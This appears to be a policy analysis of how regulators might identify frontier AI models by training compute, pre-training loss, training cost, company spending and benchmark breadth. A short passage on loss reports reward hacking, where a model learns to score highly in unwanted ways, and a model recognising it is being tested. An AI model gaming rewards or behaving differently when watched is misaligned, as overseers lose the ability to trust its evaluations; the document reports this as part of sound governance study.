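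Efficiency gains that all developers share make a fixed compute threshold go out of date, but compute can still rank the models available at a given time. The ranking fails when some developers have more efficient methods than others. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a company whose methods are one year ahead can match a rival's model with a sixth of the compute, and an outsider who knows only the two compute totals would wrongly judge the rival's model to be stronger.

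The sixfold rate may not hold for small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If much of the progress is like this, a developer with a small cluster cannot assume it needs only a sixth of the compute required last year. That would support Heim and Koessler's argument, because a minimum amount of compute would remain necessary for longer.

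Better data has a similar effect to better methods. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, used small language models to select the better parts of large text collections, and larger models trained on those selections performed better. Training compute does not reflect this improvement, because it counts every FLOP equally, whatever the quality of the text.

Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because part of the student model's ability comes from compute spent on the teacher model. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, including the compute used to train and run the teacher more than quadruples the total. The EU's rules leave out the teacher's training. This is reasonable, since the same training would otherwise be counted again for every student, but it means that a distilled model can be much more capable than its declared compute suggests.

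### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning has done more than any of this to weaken the link between capability and pre-training compute. It now goes well beyond learning from people's ratings. Developers have a model attempt mathematics or programming problems many times, check the results automatically and reinforce the attempts that succeeded. Early examples of the resulting "reasoning models" include OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering.

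Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Post-training's share of compute has since grown. It took about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's total, and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 used almost as much compute as pre-training.

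The EU's combined total includes this compute but may still not track ability. Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws that describe pre-training, and they object that there is no empirical basis for applying them to the combined total. A FLOP of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems may improve programming far more than a FLOP of pre-training, but do little for anything else. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found progress speeding up on three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

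Developers also adopted the method at different times. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of forum posts, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had its own in late 2025. The data are sparse, but if the argument is right, the two companies got quite different returns from their compute for more than a year, and no threshold could have accounted for that.

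A reasoning model also uses more computation each time it answers. Writing 50,000 tokens of working takes at least 100 times as much computation as writing 500, and none of it counts as training compute. Epoch AI's score for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a setting labelled 64,000 tokens of thinking, and the same trained model would probably score lower with less thinking. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. A regulator comparing two models' abilities needs to know both how much computation went into training each model and how much each could use on the test.

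### Hooker's critique and the replies

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. By her reasoning, a threshold written into law would soon be obsolete.

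Heim and Koessler reply that the essay raises some real problems but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes the existing laws inaccurately. The 2023 US executive order required a company that passed 10^26 operations to notify the government and report on its security measures and safety tests. In the EU, a provider can contest the presumption. Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds need not become obsolete, because efficiency improves gradually and regulators can update the number. They admit it is not obvious whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower it, but it should go up if the models above it prove harmless or if it starts to catch many small companies.

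Their reply works well against the complaint that compute is crude, since later tests will clear any harmless models that a first filter catches. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody may test a model that the filter never flagged, and the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama suggests that this could happen. The word "gradually" also understates the pace of change. At sixfold a year, a legislature that reviews its threshold every three years has to catch up with a factor of 216. Hooker's prediction about fixed numbers has held up better than the suggestion that regulators can comfortably keep pace, but that does not mean they should stop asking about compute.

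### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

The most important new evidence comes from a developer, Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stated on 4 December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms.

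The statement covers "most" of the models released in 2026 and names none of them, so Anthropic's most capable models could be the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, made this point in a forum discussion of the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov guessed that several versions of Claude Opus fell below 10^26, while the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more. The statement also does not cover Anthropic's unreleased models.

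backslashN reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed on social media that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is therefore broader than the pre-training count that Heim and Koessler prefer. It is less clear whether Anthropic included the compute used for synthetic data and teacher models. Both count under the EU's general rule, so the EU total for a given model could be higher.

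The disclosure weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs much more than for one of 10^25. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that Anthropic had been recommending the lower threshold since June, and that this threshold might bring more Claude models under regulation. Some Claude models were therefore probably trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, compute ranks models badly here, since an efficient company's best model could appear below a less efficient company's second-best.

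It also shows that outsiders' estimates can be far off. Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic planned about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models. If those are among the models below 10^26, his guess was more than three times the actual figure. This doesn't contradict Heim and Koessler's claim that others can verify compute, because they mean cloud companies with access to usage records. But their claim doesn't support thresholds that rely on public estimates.

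Anthropic still needs a lot of computing power. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that money also pays for experiments and answering customers, among other things. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The compute behind a company's discoveries may matter more than ever, but it isn't counted in the training total for any one model. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post.

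### Pre-training loss as a more direct measure

If compute matters because it lowers loss, a regulator could ask for the loss itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in November that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, e raised to the power of the loss.) Pachocki published OpenAI's record to start the process, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's.

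Loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute, so it corrects some of the errors described above. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and does not hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is later than compute can be estimated but before the finished model can be tested.

The published loss curves can be used to compare only models from the same company, because OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data, and Anthropic uses a different data set and scale. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's models in the public configuration.

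| Developer | Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
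| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Over several years, capability clearly rises as loss falls, but over shorter periods it often doesn't. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability because of later training. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model. In a smaller reversal among Anthropic's recent models, Opus 5.5 scored higher than an unreleased model with a lower loss.

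*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's pretraining loss curve for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR estimates that the acceleration was between four and ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, but measures of ability did not accelerate as much.

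This pattern has several possible explanations. A METR note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once. That would explain the sudden fall in loss, and reinforcement learning could have kept ability rising in the meantime. Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI divided text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, which may affect a per-token average, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

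Even a perfect measurement would not show which abilities go with which loss. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), but OpenAI could only see this afterwards. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the curve.

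Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it ignores reinforcement learning. Second, developers can easily make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by training partly towards a different objective. Third, a cap on pre-training might push companies towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to get high scores in unwanted ways. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

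That last drawback matters mainly for a cap on development. A regulator who only wants to know which models to examine should worry more about the other two. They mean that a high loss is no reason to leave a model unexamined, although an unusually low loss is still a good reason to examine one early. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan describing loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

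An independent evaluator could make the loss figures more comparable by testing every company's pre-trained model on the same secret collection of text and averaging the loss per character instead of per token. A model would still do better if its training data resembled that collection. A developer could also still make its loss look worse at very little expense, because customers never see the pre-trained model, whereas making the finished model perform worse would reduce sales.

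## Estimating training investment

Training investment is the money a developer spends to produce a model. Developers budget for a model before they build it, so this figure, like training compute, is available early. EU law mentions cost only as a stand-in for compute, but several American proposals have used spending thresholds to decide which developers should have heavier duties. Such a threshold means little unless the law defines which expenses count. Reasonable figures for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, range from $40 million to $800 million depending on what is included.

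### What a cost figure includes

The easiest figure to calculate is the rental price of the final training run, which produces the released model. It is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a cloud company's hourly rate per chip. That rate covers hardware, electricity and the cloud company's profit, so it usually overstates the cost for a developer that owns its chips or has negotiated a discount.

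Hardware depreciation plus energy comes closer to what such a developer really pays. The chips are still worth something after the run, so this method counts only the value they lose during it, and adds the electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assume that AI hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year, because better chips keep appearing. To get an hourly cost they use a straight line, which works out at a loss of 32% of the starting value per year. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, is worth $30,000 when training begins:

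$30,000 × 0.32 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ $1.10 per chip-hour

Rental prices gave totals about twice as high on average.

A fuller estimate also includes staff and the compute used for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final training run. For staff, they generally started from the number of contributors named on the research paper (284 for GPT-4), guessed the share of working time each gave, typically 20%, and multiplied by a median pay of $330,000 a year. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of the four models they examined. Much of the staff cost was equity, and excluding it lowers the staff portion to a third at most.

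The broadest figure is all the research spending behind a model, including spending on ideas the company abandoned and models it never released. Nobody can divide this spending exactly among models, because one discovery may improve several of them.

The table applies these definitions to GPT-4 and also gives the price of buying the hardware outright. The rental figure assumes the average ratio of two to one. The development figure is inferred from $90 million of hardware costs and hardware's share of the total, which was 47% to 64% for the four models.

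| Figure | What it covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation plus energy | Final run only | $40 million |
| Rental price | Final run only | Roughly $80 million |
| Development cost | Final run, experiments, failed attempts and staff | Roughly $140 to $190 million |
| Research spending | Everything the company spent on research in the period | No published figure |
| Hardware purchase | All the chips, servers and networking, bought new | $800 million |

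The purchase price of the chips affects who can enter the market, because a developer needs the $800 million up front. It is a poor measure of the model, because the developer then uses the same chips to train the next one. None of the GPT-4 figures includes the cost of acquiring training data.

Cottier and colleagues also measured how fast costs rose across 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at its release. The combined cost of depreciation and energy grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and estimates based on rental prices grew at nearly the same rate. Starting from GPT-4, they projected that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They assumed that developers would keep enlarging their final runs at the old pace, but several have since stopped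 doing so.

### From FLOP to dollars

Anyone with an estimate of training compute can turn it into a rental price:

cost = training compute ÷ effective operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

The effective operations are the chip's peak speed times its utilisation times 3,600 seconds. For DeepSeek-V3, a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 33% give about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that gives about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. (The 33% was itself worked out from DeepSeek's reported hours, so the match is no independent check.)

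The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the model's training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of this, and post-training for only $10,000. The $2 is DeepSeek's assumed rental price, not what it actually paid. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates a similar 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's design, but puts the cost at just $2.9 million because it assumes a price of less than $1.20 an hour.

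An outsider who did not know the GPU-hours would estimate the cost less accurately. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour for Chinese developers. For DeepSeek-V3, the extremes of those ranges give a cost of $4 million to $18.5 million. Cost estimates made this way have all the uncertainty of the compute estimate, plus uncertainty about the price.

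DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research, trial runs, salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips. At the $30,000 each assumed above, the chips would cost about $61 million. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) add that the figure excludes the training of the R1 model that DeepSeek used as a teacher, and they call the figure misleadingly low.

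DeepSeek's reported cost for its final training run is misleading mainly when someone compares it with another company's whole budget. Comparing it with the cost of another model's final run works well. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $62 million at the same rate of $2 per chip-hour. If DeepSeek's reported hours are true, its final run was about eleven times cheaper.

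### What recent models cost

The table shows what the final training runs of some newer models would cost at $2 per GPU-hour. The GPU-hours for gpt-oss, Apertus and MiniMax-M1 come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the last row, is based on the assumption that it needed as many GPU-hours per operation as DeepSeek-V3.

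| Model | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning only | 258,000 | $0.5 million |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight model) | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Apertus-70B | About 6 million | $12 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 86 to 396 million | $170 to $790 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 8.2 million | $16 million |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is almost exactly at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a developer can reach that threshold for about the annual rent of a few large office buildings. The cost range for GPT-4.5 is so wide because its lower end is the product of all the low estimates and its upper end is the product of all the high ones, but even the lower end is ten times the cost of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

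Developers spend much more on finding out what to train than on the final training run. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final runs with their total spending on research compute. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their figures when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
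|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three shares are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending is an estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. OpenAI's total is based on press reports of documents shown to investors, which still contained a forecast for the last quarter. The total also depends on how Epoch AI treated $1 billion of research computing that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion. Still, the shares would have to be far off for final runs to be the larger part of the spending.

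These companies spent between four and ten times as much on research compute as on final runs, whereas Cottier and colleagues assumed a ratio between 1.2 and 4. Part of the difference is that a company's total includes work on later models and on models it never released. If the companies' ratios applied to DeepSeek-V3, the research compute behind it would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. That range is a guess based on three other companies, but it is more suitable than $5.6 million for comparison with a rival's budget.

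Figures for the final training run and for total development can also rank models differently. OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A regulator looking only at the final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was investing less.

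For 2026, there are good figures for companies but almost none for individual models. Kaplan's statement that most of the year's Claude models took under 10^26 operations gives a rough ceiling for those models. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. At $2.60 per GPU-hour, the total cost is about $180 million.

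Reinforcement learning could raise the cost, because chips run far below their peak while a model generates answers. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this work in one place and 1% to 10% in another. If a fifth of the operations ran at 10% and the rest at 40%, the two parts would take equal chip-hours and the total cost would be about $290 million. Even that would be only 3% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The H100 is only a stand-in for the Amazon and Google chips that Anthropic also uses.

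### What cost adds to compute

Training cost can include data, staff and failed runs, which a compute total leaves out. Casper and colleagues note that paying people to write training text is expensive but avoids the heavy computing needed to generate cheaper text with a model. A developer facing only a compute threshold could stay below it by buying human-written data. They therefore want separate compute and cost thresholds, with a model covered if it exceeds either.

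Spending also helps estimate training investment when compute can't be counted. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company has no count of the operations used to generate it, but does have an invoice that an auditor can examine.

Casper and colleagues would count all the technical work on a model, including discarded versions and the training of teacher models. They reject the narrower guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which recommends counting only the training that leads directly to the final model. Their own cost figure excludes salaries, hardware purchases and anything a developer gets free from others, such as an open model. To stop a developer from releasing its own half-finished model and then treating it as free, they suggest counting anything the developer released within the previous six months or so. They would also exclude work done only to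 reduce risks to society, if the developer can justify this in an itemised report.

Training cost is hard to use as a measure because the same computing has many prices. Epoch AI finds that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would let a fixed sum buy steadily more operations. In 2026, however, computing prices rose. Prices also depend on the contract. In its stock market filing, Anthropic attributes much of its third-quarter operating loss to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports the company's statement that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Two identical training runs could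 fall on opposite sides of a dollar threshold because one developer booked its chips earlier.

A cloud company that owns part of a developer can charge it less in return for shares or a portion of later sales. The discount would hide some of the investment. A law can prevent this by requiring every chip-hour to be valued at the market rate, but the cost of computing is then little more than the amount of compute expressed in money. Cost adds the most information when it includes spending on things other than chips, but accountants can classify that spending in different ways.

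Estimates of spending can depend heavily on how staff costs are classified. Anthropic's third-quarter loss, for example, partly reflects a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. A rule about "spending" must specify whether such charges and share grants count. A large group must also decide how much of a shared resource to attribute to AI research. Google's chips train Gemini, serve cloud customers and select what people see in its other products, and Epoch AI could only guess that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of them.

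A cost figure is therefore most useful alongside compute, for identifying projects that look small by one measure and large by the other. It would be a poor replacement for compute because cost estimates are even more disputed than compute estimates.

### Money triggers in American bills

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of certain models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Its final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. The sponsors added the $100 million condition because critics expected cheaper computing to bring a growing number of ordinary models over 10^26 operations. The bill valued compute at average cloud prices at the start of training, so a private discount would not have affected whether a model was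 covered.

A model had to meet both the compute and the cost conditions, so the cost condition could only exclude models from the law. Casper and colleagues would instead use a cost test to include more models. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, the same run would cost $83 million after two years, and the law would no longer cover the model. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year, so reaching a given level of ability would take one thirty-sixth of the compute after two years. The $100 million condition would have protected small companies, as intended, but as training costs fell it would also have exempted more capable and potentially more dangerous models.

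New York's RAISE Act moved towards judging the company. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A frontier model had to pass the same two tests as in SB 1047, or be distilled from one that did at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Compute totals tend to understate distilled models, and the second route addressed this. The amended law uses the developer's revenue instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that the laws and codes for frontier AI have converged on similar duties but still differ on what to govern.

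Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the trigger for regulation should be the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI R&D in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer this figure as an illustration. A legislature could choose another, count only compute spending, or combine the spending test with a compute threshold for models.

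They first point to how quickly models change. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that did better at coding and mathematics than many larger ones and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They also list questions about counting compute that states could answer differently, such as whether to include a failed training technique. Using a company's annual spending as the measure avoids most of these questions. It also removes the need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the law could require the company to report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running.

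Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks arise from the company as a whole. A developer might let a rival state steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in one department can quickly make a safe product dangerous, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills do not change after leaving the factory.

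A company could try to divide its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that an attempt would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for independent partners, such as a cloud company that does part of the research at its own expense. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer, which would cover this case.

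Underinclusion is a more serious problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer to it. Dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's total expenses at $314 million for the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai's at $312 million for the first six, so neither was close to $1 billion in research spending. Yet companies with a fraction of the leaders' compute can come near them on at least some benchmarks, as Epoch AI says of DeepSeek. The test would probably also have missed Anthropic in 2023, when the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

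Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company trigger to need fewer updates than a model trigger, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That is plausible for the list of companies but not for the spending threshold. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, and a $1 billion threshold is 2% of that. A fixed threshold would gradually cover companies far from the frontier. A legislature could instead set the threshold as a share of the largest developer's spending, but smaller companies would then have to know a competitor's budget to find out whether the law applied to them.

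Even a well-chosen research budget threshold identifies only developers, not individual models. A company above the threshold may release a flagship model and a small translation tool in the same month. A regulator can't tell from the company's budget which to examine first, so it still needs evidence about each model.

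## Measuring breadth of ability without extra training

Training compute and training cost describe what a developer puts into a model. Under Annex XIII(e) of the AI Act, the Commission must also consider what the model can do, including how many tasks it performs without additional training. "Without additional training" means the model's parameters stay the same. A tester can still explain a task in the prompt or include a few worked examples, because neither changes the parameters.

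The number of tasks a model can do depends on what counts as one task and how well the model has to do it, and the Act defines neither.

### Breadth and level

Suppose a tester gives two models the same ten tasks and scores each task from 0 to 1. The first model scores 0.7 on every task, while the second gets seven perfect scores and three zeros. With a pass mark of 0.6, the first model passes all ten tasks and the second passes seven. With a pass mark of 0.8, the first passes none and the second still passes seven. Both models average 0.7, and which one looks broader depends only on the pass mark.

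The result also depends on how the tester divides abilities into tasks. Suppose one of the uneven model's perfect scores is for translation, and the model translates equally well into ten languages. If the tester counts each language as a separate task, the model passes 16 out of 19 tasks instead of 7 out of 10.

Part of the difficulty is that a single count mixes breadth, the range of tasks a model can handle, with level, how well it handles them. AlphaGo Zero reached an extremely high level at Go but had almost no breadth. A regulator needs to know a model's breadth to decide whether it is general-purpose. Level matters more for systemic risk, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

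### Testing for generality

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) paid outside experts to work on both questions. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, try to avoid counting tasks by measuring the abilities behind them. They start from a list of 14 abilities, which earlier researchers had drawn up from theories of human intelligence, and keep four:

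- attention and search, such as finding the relevant sentence in a long document;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as working out a rule from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They leave out abilities such as physical movement, which a model can lack and still be general-purpose. They also accept that someone else could reasonably choose a different four.

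The method measures these abilities with more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability every question requires. For example, a question might need very little searching but a lot of reasoning. To measure the tested model's reasoning ability, the tester groups the questions by how much reasoning they need and finds the level at which the model gets half of them right. At each level, the tester drops any question that requires more of another ability than reasoning, so that a model doesn't get a low reasoning score because it failed to find something in a long text.

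The ratings also help predict how a model will do on new questions, which is good evidence that they measure something real. For a pair of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictions give the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time.

Burden and colleagues would also like to tie the scale to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. This would be easy to check at the lower levels but not at level 5, where a tester would need around 100,000 people to expect one correct answer. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions and recruiting experts for the hardest ones. The scale would therefore have the least human evidence at its top levels, where the most capable models score.

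The regulator then has to combine the scores for the four abilities. It could require a pass in at least three of them, or take an average. The ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. The harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals) falls sharply when any score is low, and the uneven model in the ten-task example would get a harmonic mean of zero. The choice of average made little difference for the 15 language models in the study, because most models scored about equally well on every ability. GPT-4o, for example, had an ordinary average of 3.90 and a harmonic mean of 3.84.

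The choice of threshold mattered much more. With the ordinary average, eight of the 15 models reach 3.0, four reach 4.0 and only OpenAI's o1 reaches 4.5. The table gives some of the scores.

| Model | Average ability |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |

Burden and colleagues don't set a threshold, but they describe 4.0 as a level that seems to capture models people intuitively consider general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. However, GPT-4o would fall short of 4.0 by their own figures. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would pass, although it is hard to see how that model is more general than GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo would fail even at 3.0, even though people used it for many different tasks.

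These results make more sense as measurements of the models' level of ability than of its breadth. Almost all the models in the study can attempt almost any task someone can put into words, so a threshold between 3 and 4.5 mostly separates better general models from worse ones. A regulator could still use the framework to identify a model with one very weak ability by looking at the four scores separately instead of only averaging them.

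### The Commission's shortcut

The Commission's test for general-purpose models is much simpler. A model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. The output condition is a proxy for breadth, because a model that can write freely can at least attempt most written tasks. Recital 99 of the Act, which Burden and colleagues quote, makes a similar point about models that generate content flexibly. The compute condition is a rough guide to whether the model is competent.

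The test produces both false positives and false negatives. A large speech-transcription model can pass it. Llama 2 7B falls just short, although it easily meets Recital 98's marker for significant generality, which is at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data.

Even so, the shortcut is probably the better choice for this first decision. A provider can apply it before training, at no cost, and the duties that follow are fairly light. But it doesn't help identify the most advanced general-purpose models, since nearly every commercial language model passes.

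### Combining benchmarks into one score

For that decision, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a chosen reference model. They want benchmarks that are widely accepted, publicly available and different from one another. A benchmark should also be cheap to run, which they put at roughly $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time, and the best models should not already be getting nearly everything right. They propose six:

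| Benchmark | What the model does |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answers questions on many subjects, with ten options each |
| GPQA-diamond | Answers science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes |
| MATH-level-5 | Solves the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics |
| HumanEval | Writes short computer programs |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of its 500 tasks) | Fixes faults in real software |
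| MLE-bench (a smaller version) | Builds machine learning systems |

Their worked example uses only the first four, which they ran on 33 models. These four need no tools and little independent action, so the example doesn't cover autonomy or access to tools, which Annex XIII(e) also mentions. It also leaves out images and sound, and mostly leaves out languages other than English.

The analyst first standardises the results on each benchmark by subtracting the average score of all the models from each model's score, then dividing by the spread of the scores. Otherwise, a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than one where the scores are close together.

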